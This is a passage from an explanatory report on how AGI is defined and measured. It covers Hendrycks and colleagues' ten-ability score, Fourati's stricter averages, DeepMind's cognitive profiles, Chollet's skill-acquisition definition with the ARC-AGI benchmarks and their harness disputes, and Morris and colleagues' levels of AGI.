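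To test long-term memory storage, the examiner might introduce the system to some fictional people or give it a 3,000-word story. The examiner then asks questions in a new session, after 48 hours' worth of other experiences, and the system can't search the internet. These conditions prevent the system from passing by keeping the whole conversation in its context window, which would count as working memory.

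Because of the pass marks, a system can improve a lot without gaining any points. For example, it gets four points for avoiding *hallucinations*, or invented facts, if it hallucinates on fewer than 5% of a set of factual questions, so a system that went from 50% to 6% would still get zero. For visual perception, a system earns two points if it passes one to four of five tasks, and four points if it passes all five.

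The pass marks also vary in difficulty. The speed tests require the average performance of a well-educated adult, but full marks for the pattern puzzles require beating 90% of people, and the top grade in an Advanced Placement exam puts someone roughly in the top fifth of candidates. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that 100% represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything on the list, not just anyone with a degree. Many graduates would presumably not meet this standard for AGI. The tests also favour Americans, or at least English speakers. For example, one test involves giving the next word of "White Christmas".

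The framework describes tasks but has no official set of test questions. Anyone can grade a system by hand with the best tests available at the time. This should help the framework outlast any particular test, but it also means that two honest graders can arrive at different scores.

### The profiles of GPT-4 and GPT-5

Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-4 (2023) an overall score of 27% and GPT-5 (2025) 57%. The models' *cognitive profiles*, their separate scores on each ability, are more informative.

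| Ability (10 points each) | Examples of what the tests cover | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Comprehension, essays, proofreading | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic, geometry, probability, calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction, finding rules, planning, inferring other people's beliefs | 0 | 7 |
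| Working memory | Holding and changing words, sounds and images | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Remembering people, stories and instructions days later | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Producing ideas quickly, avoiding invented facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Recognising, creating and reasoning about images | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribing speech, speaking naturally, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
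| Speed | Reading, sums, reaction times, moving a mouse | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 gained most in reasoning, mathematics and hearing. It still lost half the points for the pattern puzzles and failed a card-sorting test in which the player must work out a hidden rule from "right" or "wrong" feedback, then notice when the rule changes. It transcribed speech as well as people do but scored zero on rhythm and musical judgement. Neither model could store new long-term memories, and neither passed the hallucination test.

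These results are for a model released in August 2025, so readers can infer little from them about the models of late 2026. In August 2026, the website that Hendrycks and colleagues maintain for the definition still showed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. In 2025 they predicted that no system was likely to reach 100% within a year. Without scores for newer models, it is hard to say how close any came.

### Why each ability counts for 10%

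Hendrycks and colleagues give all ten abilities equal weight because they are uncertain which matter most, and they concede that other weightings could be reasonable. In people, tests of on-the-spot reasoning predict performance on many other mental tests, but they do not give reasoning extra weight because the same correlation may not hold in AI systems.

But equal weighting still depends on a choice about how to divide up the abilities. The framework combines three of CHC's broad abilities into "speed" and two into "general knowledge". If it had kept them separate, there would have been thirteen abilities, and the three speed abilities together would have counted for 23% of the score instead of 10%. The weights within each ability are also debatable. Transcribing speech is worth four points and planning is worth one, though few employers or philosophers would consider transcription the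 more important sign of intelligence.

The choice of weights hardly affects the score of someone whose abilities are all at about the same level, but it can greatly change the score of a system with uneven abilities. For example, if knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics each counted for 20%, and the other seven abilities shared the remaining 40% equally, GPT-5's score would rise from 57% to 74%.

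### Ninety per cent without a memory

Adding up the points causes a further problem, whatever the weights. A system with full marks on nine abilities and zero on long-term memory storage would score 90%. Hendrycks and colleagues raise this example and say it would have a kind of amnesia that would severely limit what it could do. They recommend always publishing the profile along with the total.

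Fourati thinks the total should be calculated differently. An ordinary average lets strength in one ability make up for weakness in another, which he calls *compensability*. He proposes a family of averages that allow this to different degrees, depending on a number *p*. Each is calculated by raising every score to the power *p*, taking the ordinary average of the results, and raising that average to the power 1/*p*.

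When *p* is 1, this is the ordinary average. When *p* is 0.5, it averages the square roots of the scores and squares the answer, so the system with amnesia gets 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. As *p* approaches 0, the formula becomes the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, so a single zero makes the result zero. Lower values of *p* are stricter still, and as *p* goes to negative infinity, only the worst score counts. Fourati's final measure averages the results over all values of *p* from −1 to 1.

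The choice's effect on a system with nine perfect scores depends on whether its memory storage score is 0% or 10%.

| Way of combining the scores | Memory at 0% | Memory at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary average (*p* = 1) | 90% | 91% |
| *p* = 0.5 | 81% | 87% |
| Geometric mean (*p* = 0) | 0% | 79% |
| Harmonic mean (*p* = −1) | 0% | 53% |
| Lowest score | 0% | 10% |
| Fourati's measure | About 38% | About 77% |

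On Fourati's measure, GPT-4 scores 7% and GPT-5 scores 24%. (He puts GPT-5's ordinary average at 58%, a point above the current figure.) He argues that this is more realistic because human abilities depend on one another and a complex system is often only as good as its weakest part. He also points out that GPT-5's scores on a difficult reasoning benchmark, between 10% and 18%, are closer to 24% than to 58%. This is weak support because percentages on two different tests aren't on the same scale, and a harder or easier benchmark would have matched a different average.

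The table also shows a drawback of the stricter averages. With the geometric mean, the score depends almost entirely on whether a very poor memory counts as zero or as slightly more than zero. A system that remembers a tenth of what it should is still badly impaired, but its score jumps from 0% to 79%. To avoid multiplying by zero, Fourati replaces each zero with a tiny positive number, and so reports a geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5, when strictly it is 0%. The choice of replacement is essentially arbitrary, and a number a thousand times smaller would lower the 16% to about 8%.

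It also isn't obvious that one missing ability should rule out general intelligence. A blind professor would get no points for visual processing, so the geometric mean would give her an AGI score of zero. The argument requires memory storage to be a bottleneck, but it wasn't one in mathematics, where GPT-5 got full marks with no long-term memory storage. It may well be a bottleneck in a job that lasts for weeks. How much a missing ability matters depends on the task, so no formula for combining the ten scores can account for it without specifying the tasks.

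Fourati agrees that no single number can capture general intelligence. He has also applied his formula to the results of models such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 on 17 ordinary AI benchmarks, and found that models with similar averages could differ considerably in how evenly they performed. But those benchmarks don't cover the ten abilities, so they can't be used to update the cognitive profile.

### Google DeepMind's cognitive profiles

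Google DeepMind's framework of March 2026 does without a total altogether. Burnell and colleagues object that existing efforts, including the one by Hendrycks and colleagues, don't cover the full breadth of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with human performance. Their own list has eight basic faculties:

- perception, which covers images, sound and text;
- generation, meaning the production of text, speech and actions;
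- attention, including the ability to ignore distractions;
- learning;
- memory;
- reasoning;
- metacognition, which is knowledge and control of one's own thinking, such as knowing how likely one is to be right;
- executive functions, such as planning and suppressing a habitual response.

Two further faculties, problem solving and social cognition, are composites because they draw on several of the others at once. Social cognition includes working out what other people believe and negotiating with them.

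The two lists overlap less than one might expect. Burnell and colleagues treat metacognition, attention and social cognition as separate faculties, but these hardly feature in the 2025 score, where inferring other people's beliefs is worth two points out of a hundred. Speed is worth up to ten points in the 2025 score, but Burnell and colleagues leave it off their list because it depends partly on hardware and network connections. They still want researchers to measure it for every faculty.

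Their evaluation has three stages. First, the system attempts a wide range of tasks, each aimed at a particular ability. The tasks should be *held out*, meaning developers can't see them in advance and the system can't have learned the answers in training. An independent party should check the tasks and the results. The tasks should also vary in format, since a system may do well on multiple-choice questions for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested.

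Next, a large sample of people does the same tasks under the same conditions, including the same instructions and tools. Burnell and colleagues propose a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school, a broader group than the well-educated adults of the earlier definition. Measurements of what these people can do replace pass marks chosen by researchers.

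Finally, the researchers calculate the percentage of the people that the system outperforms on each faculty. They should also report how uncertain each result is, partly because an AI system can give very different answers when it attempts the same task twice.

Burnell and colleagues count a system as matching half the sample if it scores above the median on all ten faculties. Such a system outscores at least half the sample on each faculty, but it may match far fewer than half the people on all ten at once. Suppose that human scores follow a bell curve and that every pair of faculties has a correlation of 0.5. Only one person in eleven would then score below the median on all ten, and the other ten in eleven would each beat a system at the median on at least one faculty. By the same calculation, only one person in eleven would score above the median on all ten, so the rule is more demanding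 than "as capable as a typical adult", since a typical adult is below the median on some faculties.

The paper's three profiles are hypothetical and show what a weak system, a good system and a superhuman system would look like. Burnell and colleagues say that the necessary tests don't exist yet, with large gaps in metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Burnell and Kelly's announcement for Google therefore came with a competition to build such tests on Kaggle, a data-science platform. The competition covered those four faculties and executive functions, according to *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)* by zxsimon, whose team won the prize for executive functions. A profile needs the human sample as well as the tests, and there seem to be no profiles of real systems so far.

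### Whether human tests suit machines

Davis's warning about giving human tests to machines applies to both frameworks. Someone who is very good at pattern puzzles will probably learn a new job quickly, even if the job involves no puzzles, but this kind of inference can fail badly for a machine. GPT-5 gets full marks in reading and mathematics but can't remember anything from the day before, a combination that in a person would indicate a medical condition.

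Hendrycks and colleagues reply that they treat the pattern puzzles as a direct measurement of one kind of reasoning, not as a strong indicator of a system's overall intelligence. Direct measurement works well for memory. If a system can't repeat a phone number someone gave it two days earlier, it has failed to remember the number, and we don't need a theory about human differences to see that.

This kind of testing works less well when a few examples have to represent a broad ability. The planning tests, for instance, involve arranging trips and stacking blocks. A person who passed them could probably plan a house move, but a machine might have practised on thousands of similar puzzles and be unable to plan much else. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend rewording questions and trying similar new ones, and they usually treat success on a published dataset as necessary but not sufficient. Burnell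 and colleagues use held-out tasks for the same reason. These precautions make memorised answers less of a problem, but they can't guarantee that a set of tasks broad enough to test people is also broad enough to test machines.

There is some evidence that machines' abilities are correlated too. Hendrycks and colleagues cite two 2024 studies that found that a variety of AI capabilities correlate strongly with the amount of computing power used in training. But this might only mean that bigger models are better at most things. To find out whether the ten human categories fit machines, researchers would have to run a factor analysis on the scores of many AI systems and see whether the same groups of tests emerged.

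A list of abilities can also leave out something that people take for granted. Burnell and colleagues are less likely to miss such abilities because they don't rely only on differences between healthy adults. They also use laboratory experiments, brain imaging and studies of patients, where an injury can reveal an ability that the patient has lost but nearly everyone else has. They still expect their list to change, because some human faculties may turn out to be irrelevant to machines, and machines already have abilities that people lack, such as perceiving distance with lasers.

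*Humanitas ex machina*, an unsigned blog post, argues that the human standard is a mistake. It objects that DeepMind's list omits creativity and that both the list and the field reduce human intelligence to what someone can do at a computer. Burnell and colleagues discuss creativity, but think that it may be too subjective to test separately and that the list already covers several of its components. They also include control of a body or robot, although they leave touch and smell for later.

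The post is more convincing when it argues that comparing a system with people doesn't show how dangerous the system is or whether it deserves moral consideration. A system can do serious harm while being worse than people at many things, and infants and many animals receive moral consideration although they can't do physics. Neither framework claims to answer these questions, but readers may assume that the label "human-level" answers them.

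### Getting human results by other means

Both frameworks test what a system can do. Burnell and colleagues explicitly disregard how it does it, so a system can have human-like cognition in their sense without working anything like a brain. This seems reasonable if the question is whether a machine has the same range of abilities as a person.

Burnell and colleagues don't follow this entirely. Their definition of reasoning typically excludes automatic pattern matching, so it depends partly on how a system reaches its answer. A system's method also affects how it performs outside the test. Language models process text as chunks of characters rather than individual letters. According to Burnell and colleagues, this helps explain why models have had trouble with spelling and why small changes to a text can cause errors. A model might match people on a reading test and still fail on a page with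 a few odd misprints that a person would barely notice.

The hardest cases involve tools. Burnell and colleagues want to test the whole system, including the *harness*, the software that gives a model tools, memory and a way to act. They argue that separating the model from the rest is increasingly impractical, and that people will use the whole system anyway. They admit that this is a bit like saying that someone becomes more intelligent when you hand them a calculator. Allowing tools can also defeat the purpose of a test, since a system that looks up the date of a battle on the internet hasn't shown that it remembers any history.

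Hendrycks and colleagues switch off external tools for their tests of long-term memory storage and hallucinations, although they allow search on questions about current affairs. They regard search and very long inputs as "capability contortions" that hide a weak memory. But they would accept a module added to the original model that continually adjusted it to take in new experiences.

Suppose an AI assistant saves notes about each conversation in a file and rereads them the next morning. If the file is built into the product, Burnell and colleagues would test the assistant with its notes, and it might do well on memory. Hendrycks and colleagues don't say whether such a file counts as an external tool. A grader who decided it did would disable the file, and the same assistant could score zero on memory.

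## Intelligence as the ability to learn new things

Tests of paid work and cognitive profiles both record what a system can do when tested, but not how it gained that ability. An assistant that books appointments well might have learned the job by watching a receptionist for an hour, or its developers might have trained it on every appointment book they could buy. Some researchers think intelligence lies in this difference, and that tests should measure learning. Aguilera Briones argues that task performance, psychological profile and learning efficiency are three separate quantities, not three estimates of the same one.

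### A sum over every possible environment

Shane Legg, who suggested the name "AGI" to Goertzel, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed a very general measure in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They define intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent is anything that receives observations and rewards and chooses actions, and an environment is whatever supplies the observations and rewards, such as a maze or a game of chess. Their formula is:

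Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- π is the agent.
- μ is an environment, and Σ means adding up the results for every environment that a computer could in principle simulate.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that simulates the environment. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so simple environments count most.
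- Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is the agent's universal intelligence.

Suppose there are only two environments, with programs of 3 and 5 bits, which gives them weights of 1/8 and 1/32. An agent that earns 0.8 in the simple one and nothing in the complex one scores 0.1. An agent that earns 0.4 in the simple one and a perfect 1 in the complex one scores only about 0.08.

Nobody tells the agent which environment it is in, so it usually has to learn by trying things. But the formula adds up rewards in the same way whether the agent learned its ability or was built with it. A designer could program an agent with the solutions to many simple environments, and it would score well without learning anything in them. The formula is also unusable as a test. No procedure can calculate K for every environment, and the value of K depends on the programming language, so two researchers using different languages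 could rank the same agents differently.

### Chollet's definition

François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) takes account of what went into a skill. Chollet, an AI researcher, defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency" across a range of tasks. If we leave out some weights, the intelligence that a system shows by reaching a given level of skill at one task is:

generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

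The system's overall intelligence is the average across tasks. *Priors* are the relevant knowledge the system has before it starts learning the task, whether from evolution or a programmer. *Experience* is the relevant information it receives while learning. *Generalisation difficulty* is higher the more the test differs from the situations the system practised in training.

Suppose two programs both win 60% of their hands at a newly invented card game, one after 50 practice hands and the other after ten million. In made-up units, the first might have a generalisation difficulty of 0.8, priors of 0.2 and experience of 0.2, so it scores 0.8 ÷ (0.2 + 0.2) = 2. The second might have the same priors, but experience of 0.8 and a difficulty of only 0.1, because hardly any hand in the test is new to it. It scores 0.1 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8) = 0.1. Both play equally well, but the first is twenty times as intelligent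 by this measure. A third program might win 60% with no practice because a good player had written a strategy into it, but its priors would then be large.

A cognitive profile would rate the first two programs as equals. An employer would too, unless the rules of the game kept changing. In *AI is cognitive automation, not cognitive autonomy*, Chollet classifies software that handles only what its makers planned for as automation rather than intelligence.

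Chollet's formula is hard to apply to a large language model because nobody knows how much of the model's enormous training data is relevant to a given task. His practical answer was a set of puzzles that should be new to everyone.

### Three versions of ARC-AGI

Chollet introduced the puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, alongside his definition. Each one shows a few pairs of coloured grids, in which the same hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The rule might be to complete a pattern or to make objects fall. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to another grid. The puzzles require only *core knowledge* that nearly everyone has, such as basic geometry and the idea that objects persist. Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorised answers should not help.

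Progress was slow at first. The winner of a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the puzzles with a program that searched through combinations of handwritten operations. According to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the best score was still about 34% in early 2024, although developers had scaled up language models more than 10,000-fold in the meantime. Later that year, systems that adjusted themselves to each puzzle during the test passed 50%.

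ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the grids but combined several rules or steps in one puzzle. People took about 300 seconds on an average puzzle, compared with 30 seconds in the first version. ARC Prize, the foundation that Chollet co-founded to run the tests, reported that at launch language models without extra reasoning scored 0% and reasoning systems scored in single digits (ARC Prize, 2025). By December, it had verified a score of 54%, at $30 a puzzle, for a system that the company Poetiq built on Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

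ARC-AGI-3 followed in March 2026, and the best models at the time scored below 1%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%. The best systems took about five years to score above 50% on the first version, about nine months on the second and just over five months on the third.

Faster learning is one explanation for this, but developers may also have trained their models on similar puzzles. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) suggests that this happened with the first two versions, deliberately or not, since a company can generate millions of similar puzzles and train a model on the solutions. As evidence, it cites a test in which Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly matched ARC's numbers to ARC's colours, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colours. This shows that the model had seen ARC puzzles, but it doesn't show how much they raised its score.

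Models can reach similar skill through very different training. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a model with 75 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, which the company trained only on ARC data. It solved about 76% of the public puzzles, similar to some much larger models trained on a good part of the internet. It had far less experience, but all of it was relevant, and its designers had built in the two-dimensional layout of the grids. On ARC-AGI-2, it scored about 17%. Chollet's definition doesn't easily settle whether this model is more intelligent than the larger ones, because we would have to know how much of their training data helped.

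### How ARC-AGI-3 counts moves

ARC-AGI-3 replaces puzzles with simple computer games that come with no explanation of the controls or how to win. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. They have to explore, work out how the game behaves, identify a goal and plan how to reach it. Later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

The early failures involved more than a lack of knowledge. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 repeatedly mistook new games for old ones such as Tetris or Breakout and wasted moves on the wrong theory. In one game, Opus 4.7 discovered how to rotate a container and how to pour paint, but never combined them to copy the target picture.

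To set a human standard, the foundation had ten members of the public try each game. The baseline for a level is roughly the median number of moves among the people who completed it. An AI's score for the level is the ratio of the baseline to its own number of moves, squared. If the baseline is 10 moves, an AI that needs 20 gets 25%. Testers stop the AI at five times the baseline, in this case 50 moves, where completing the level would earn 4%.

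Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first counts for 1/15 of the score and the fifth for 5/15. An AI that matched the baseline on the first three levels and then got stuck would score 40%. If it took twice as many moves on each of those levels, it would score 10%.

The exact scores depend on the foundation's choice of human baseline. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes an earlier rule that used the second-best of the ten people as the baseline. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 0.25% under that rule and 0.50% in the revised paper, which uses the median.

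ARC Prize (2026) announced ARC-AGI-3 with the words "Humans score 100%", meaning that at least two of the ten people completed each game, not that a typical person completed them all. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scored 48% on the public games, which are easier than the unpublished ones used for official scores. If that is right, Astra's 62.7% on the unpublished games was probably already better than an average person's score.

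Only moves that affect the game count towards the score, so an AI can think for any length of time between them without penalty. This makes sense for measuring how much experience of a game the AI needs, but it leaves out the cost of thinking and everything the AI learned in training. Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game. The foundation paid its human testers about $13 a game, plus $5 for each game they completed.

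### One model with two scores

Astra had two official scores on the day OpenAI released it. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% with the standard harness, the minimal software the foundation uses for every company's models, and 99.9% with a "provider adapter" that uses OpenAI's memory features.

OpenAI had complained about the standard test software, or harness, in July, when its GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. After every move, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning and kept only a record of moves and some brief notes. When that record grew too long, the harness dropped the oldest part. Sol therefore had to work out the game afresh on every turn. OpenAI kept the reasoning and, instead of deleting old history, used *compaction*, in which the model summarises a long history and continues from the summary. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%,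 and it produced about a sixth as much text.

| Model | Standard harness | Reasoning kept, with compaction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% on unpublished games, 13.3% on public ones | 38.3% on public games |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% on unpublished games | 99.9% on unpublished games |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. It also notes that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when its reasoning setting was "none", well above its best score with the standard harness. But the headline goes too far, because Sol had the same two memory features in July and still scored only 38.3% on easier games, so the model must have contributed a lot too.

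Whether the features are a fair aid depends on whether they add knowledge about the games. A harness can contain such knowledge. Researchers at Duke University built one that raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but left it at 0% on another. In Chollet's terms, the researchers had supplied the priors. A setting that lets a model remember its own thoughts adds no knowledge of any game. Chollet made much the same distinction in his reply to OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He ruled out harnesses made for the test but accepted general settings available to every customer, as long as testers report them along with the cost.

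The human testers remembered what they had been thinking a moment earlier, so the adapter seems the fairer way to compare Astra with people. The standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies. ARC Prize now reports both, but it still believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with only the notes it chooses to write down. It is not clear why general intelligence should require this, since a person who kept losing their train of thought would struggle too.

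### Why full marks did not prove AGI

With the adapter, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The foundation found that once a leading model understood a game, it generally played about as efficiently as people do. It had expected efficiency to still separate people from AI even after AI could finish the games.

ARC Prize nevertheless says it is "not claiming that it is AGI", and it warned at the launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, just as efficiently. The games are a narrow sample of those skills, with fixed rules, definite goals, and moves that always have the same effect in the same situation. A new receptionist, by contrast, has to learn from colleagues who contradict each other and may not discover a mistake for weeks.

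The foundation describes its tests as measuring the "residual gap" between AI and people, and makes a new test when AI catches up with the old one. This fits the definition of AGI as the ability to learn *any* human skill, though it could look like moving the goalposts. Under that definition, failing a test is more informative than passing it, as with Marcus's five tasks. A drawback of this method is that it never gives a clear date for AGI's arrival. At most, it could lead to a growing suspicion that nobody can think of another test that is easy for people and hard for AI.

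Others were less cautious. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said "AGI has arrived" after Astra's release, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said much the same. Neither defined AGI. Other models soon caught up with Astra, and by mid-November ARC Prize's *Results* listed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic above 97%. But the skill was still far from universal. Meta's Muse Spark Open scored 89% on the first version of the test and 0.42% on the third.

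### Speed of adaptation

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), Goldfeder, Wyder and two colleagues, including the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, share Chollet's interest in learning but want to abandon the term "AGI". They would replace it with *Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, a system that can adapt to exceed people at any task people can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks people can't do. They would measure it by how quickly it learns new tasks, but a system that learned very quickly and never surpassed people would not meet the definition.

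Goldfeder and colleagues object to "general" because they think human intelligence is specialised. Evolution made people good at what helped them survive, and we overlook what we can't do. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player ever, but an ordinary computer program beats him easily. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replies that they confuse general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people never have enough of these, and in practice can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

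That may be true, but it doesn't show that researchers should build specialists. Goldfeder and colleagues appeal to the "No Free Lunch" theorem, which implies that no learning method is best on every possible problem. But people care about a small, orderly set of problems, and one system might be best at many of them. On ARC-AGI-1, general models now reach 98.5%, while Cognizant's specialist reached 76%, or about 80% when eight copies worked together. The specialist was cheaper, since training and testing it took about four hours on a single chip.

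"Speed" also needs a unit. A program might play ten million hands of the card game against itself overnight and beat everyone the next morning. It would have learned quickly in terms of hours, but very inefficiently by Chollet's measure because it needed so many hands. Goldfeder and colleagues speak favourably of this kind of self-play, so the choice of unit matters for their proposal. They also leave "useful" undefined and say their argument doesn't depend on it, but a tester can't choose tasks without some definition. The phrase "economically valuable" in OpenAI's charter has the same problem.

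*Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) treats adaptability as a stage on the way to AGI, not a replacement for it. At this stage, a system would change its own parameters, structure and way of learning to suit a problem, without human intervention. The book proposes measuring this by how few settings people still have to choose. It acknowledges that developers could cheat on this measure by making those choices earlier, during training.

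### Learning within a session

Astra doesn't change its parameters while it plays. It keeps what it learns about a game in its notes, stored reasoning and summaries, and researchers call this *in-context learning*. *Continual learning* usually means acquiring one skill after another over a long period without losing the earlier ones. Whether in-context learning can count as continual learning is disputed.

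The argument for counting this as learning is that it shouldn't matter where the knowledge is stored. People also rely on notes, and a student who keeps a notebook still learns. Astra starts a game knowing nothing about it and finishes it in fewer moves than most people need. OpenAI describes Sol as much better at "learning over time" once it could remember its earlier thoughts.

Hendrycks and colleagues take the stricter view, and designed their memory test so that a system can't pass it by keeping everything in one long session. Summaries lose detail, and the loss accumulates as the system summarises its summaries. The standard ARC-AGI-3 harness carries notes only within a single game, so a model's fiftieth game does not benefit from the previous forty-nine. The human testers played about nine games in a sitting and could get better at unfamiliar games as they went along.

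Part of this dispute is about the meaning of a word, but an experiment could settle the rest. Researchers could give a system a hundred games in a row, let it keep any notes, and see whether it needed fewer moves in the later games and could still play the first one a month later. If it passed both tests, its unchanged parameters would matter much less. A system that failed might still manage a job that takes ten minutes to learn each morning, but not one that takes a person six months to learn.

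## Frameworks that grade AI by levels

Most definitions of AGI set a single threshold, so they can't distinguish a system that has come halfway from one that has barely started. In 2023, Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a scale instead, modelled on the levels of automation for self-driving cars. They rate a system on how well it performs compared with people and on how wide a range of tasks it covers, and they rate its independence separately.

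### Six principles

Morris and colleagues examined nine earlier ideas of AGI, including the Turing test, Legg's definition and OpenAI's charter. They drew six principles from the strengths and weaknesses of these ideas.

1. *Capabilities, not processes.* A system qualifies by what it can do. It need not think as people do, or be conscious.
2. *Generality and performance.* Breadth without reliability is not enough, which is why they don't accept that the chatbots of 2023 were already AGI in the full sense.
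3. *Cognitive and metacognitive tasks.* Physical work would add to a system's generality but isn't required. Learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help are.
4. *Potential, not deployment.* A system that could replace workers counts even if nobody uses it to do so.
5. *Ecological validity.* Tests should use realistic tasks that people value, even when these are harder to grade than a quiz.
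6. *The path to AGI, not a single endpoint.* Each level should have its own tests, its own risks and its own ways for people to work with the system.

The framework falls between human-like cognition and economic capability. A system could reach a high level without working like a mind internally or making any money. It still has to do things that people value, but for Morris and colleagues this includes social and artistic value. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, has proposed a test in which an AI gets $100,000 and has several months to turn it into $1 million. Morris and colleagues like the task's realism, but think profit alone is too narrow a target and could encourage harmful behaviour.

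Rating a system only on its potential is hard to reconcile with testing it realistically. Morris and colleagues rate DALL-E 2, an image generator from 2022, as "Expert", but suggest that it may only have been "Competent" in practice because most users struggled to write good prompts. They conclude that tests should approximate a system's performance in ordinary use. But then a better user interface could raise a system's level without any change to the model, so the level would no longer measure potential alone.

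### Three systems on the grid

The grid's rows are levels of performance, and its two columns are for narrow and general systems. The examples date from September 2023.

| Level | Standard | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | People doing small online tasks for a computer system |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
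| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than everyone | Stockfish, AlphaFold | None |

A system at the 90th percentile does at least as well as 90% of the comparison group. From the second level up, that group includes only adults with the relevant skill, so a test of English writing would compare the system with people who are literate and fluent in English. A general system's level is the minimum it achieves over most tasks, and it may do much better on some of them.

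The chess engine Stockfish is easy to grade. Chess is a single task with an undisputed way of deciding who won, and Stockfish beats every human player, so it doesn't matter which people we compare it with.

The ChatGPT of 2023 is harder to place because its performance varied so much between tasks. Morris and colleagues put models like it on the grid twice, as Competent Narrow AI for the tasks they did best and as Emerging AGI overall. "Narrow" can therefore describe the tasks someone chooses to look at as well as the program itself.

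A frontier agent of 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra, is the hardest system to place. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026) uses "AGI" to mean roughly the Competent level, and describes current models as already superhuman in many respects but "not yet general enough". That leaves the agent at Emerging, the same level as the ChatGPT of 2023. Yet the paper also reports that AI has produced hundreds of mathematical manuscripts in one batch and converted a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. It would be very odd to describe this as somewhat better than an unskilled person. The rating can still be correct, because a few weak areas can keep a system's rating low however well it does elsewhere.

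### How many tasks are "most"?

Suppose a test has 100 tasks. An agent reaches the 90th percentile of skilled adults on 55 of them, falls between the 50th and the 90th on 25, and does no better than an unskilled person on the remaining 20. The agent is an Expert AGI if "most" means more than half of the tasks, a Competent AGI if it means at least 80%, and an Emerging AGI if it means at least 90%.

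Morris and colleagues deliberately don't specify what percentage of tasks a system must master to reach a level. They refer variously to "most" tasks and "the majority", but expect the eventual requirement to be a very high percentage, though probably not 100%, since no person is good at everything either. A contract or law that attached consequences to a level would need to specify the percentage.

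It would also need a list of tasks. If the testers added 100 programming problems and the agent did them all at the Expert level, it would be Competent or better on 180 of 200 tasks, or 90%. Under the strictest of the three rules, it would rise from Emerging to Competent without having improved at anything. Morris and colleagues want the test to be a "living benchmark", to which testers keep adding tasks. They also suggest that some tasks, such as learning a new skill, might need to be compulsory.

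A percentage would be hard to interpret even if the list of domains were perfectly fair. Sarma and colleagues note that a system that beats people in 80% of domains may be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on the other 20%. Few employers will notice if the system falls short only in poetry and chess problems, but if it can't remember last week's instructions, it may be unable to hold any job.

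### Which people set the percentile?

The comparison group matters just as much. If one adult in twenty can program, a system that is better than every non-programmer but worse than every programmer ranks at the 95th percentile of all adults and at the bottom among adults who can program.

Morris and colleagues rate DALL-E 2 as Expert because most people can't draw such good pictures. They seem to forget their own rule, which calls for a comparison with people who can draw well. DALL-E 2 often gave hands the wrong number of fingers, so it might have scored lower in that comparison.

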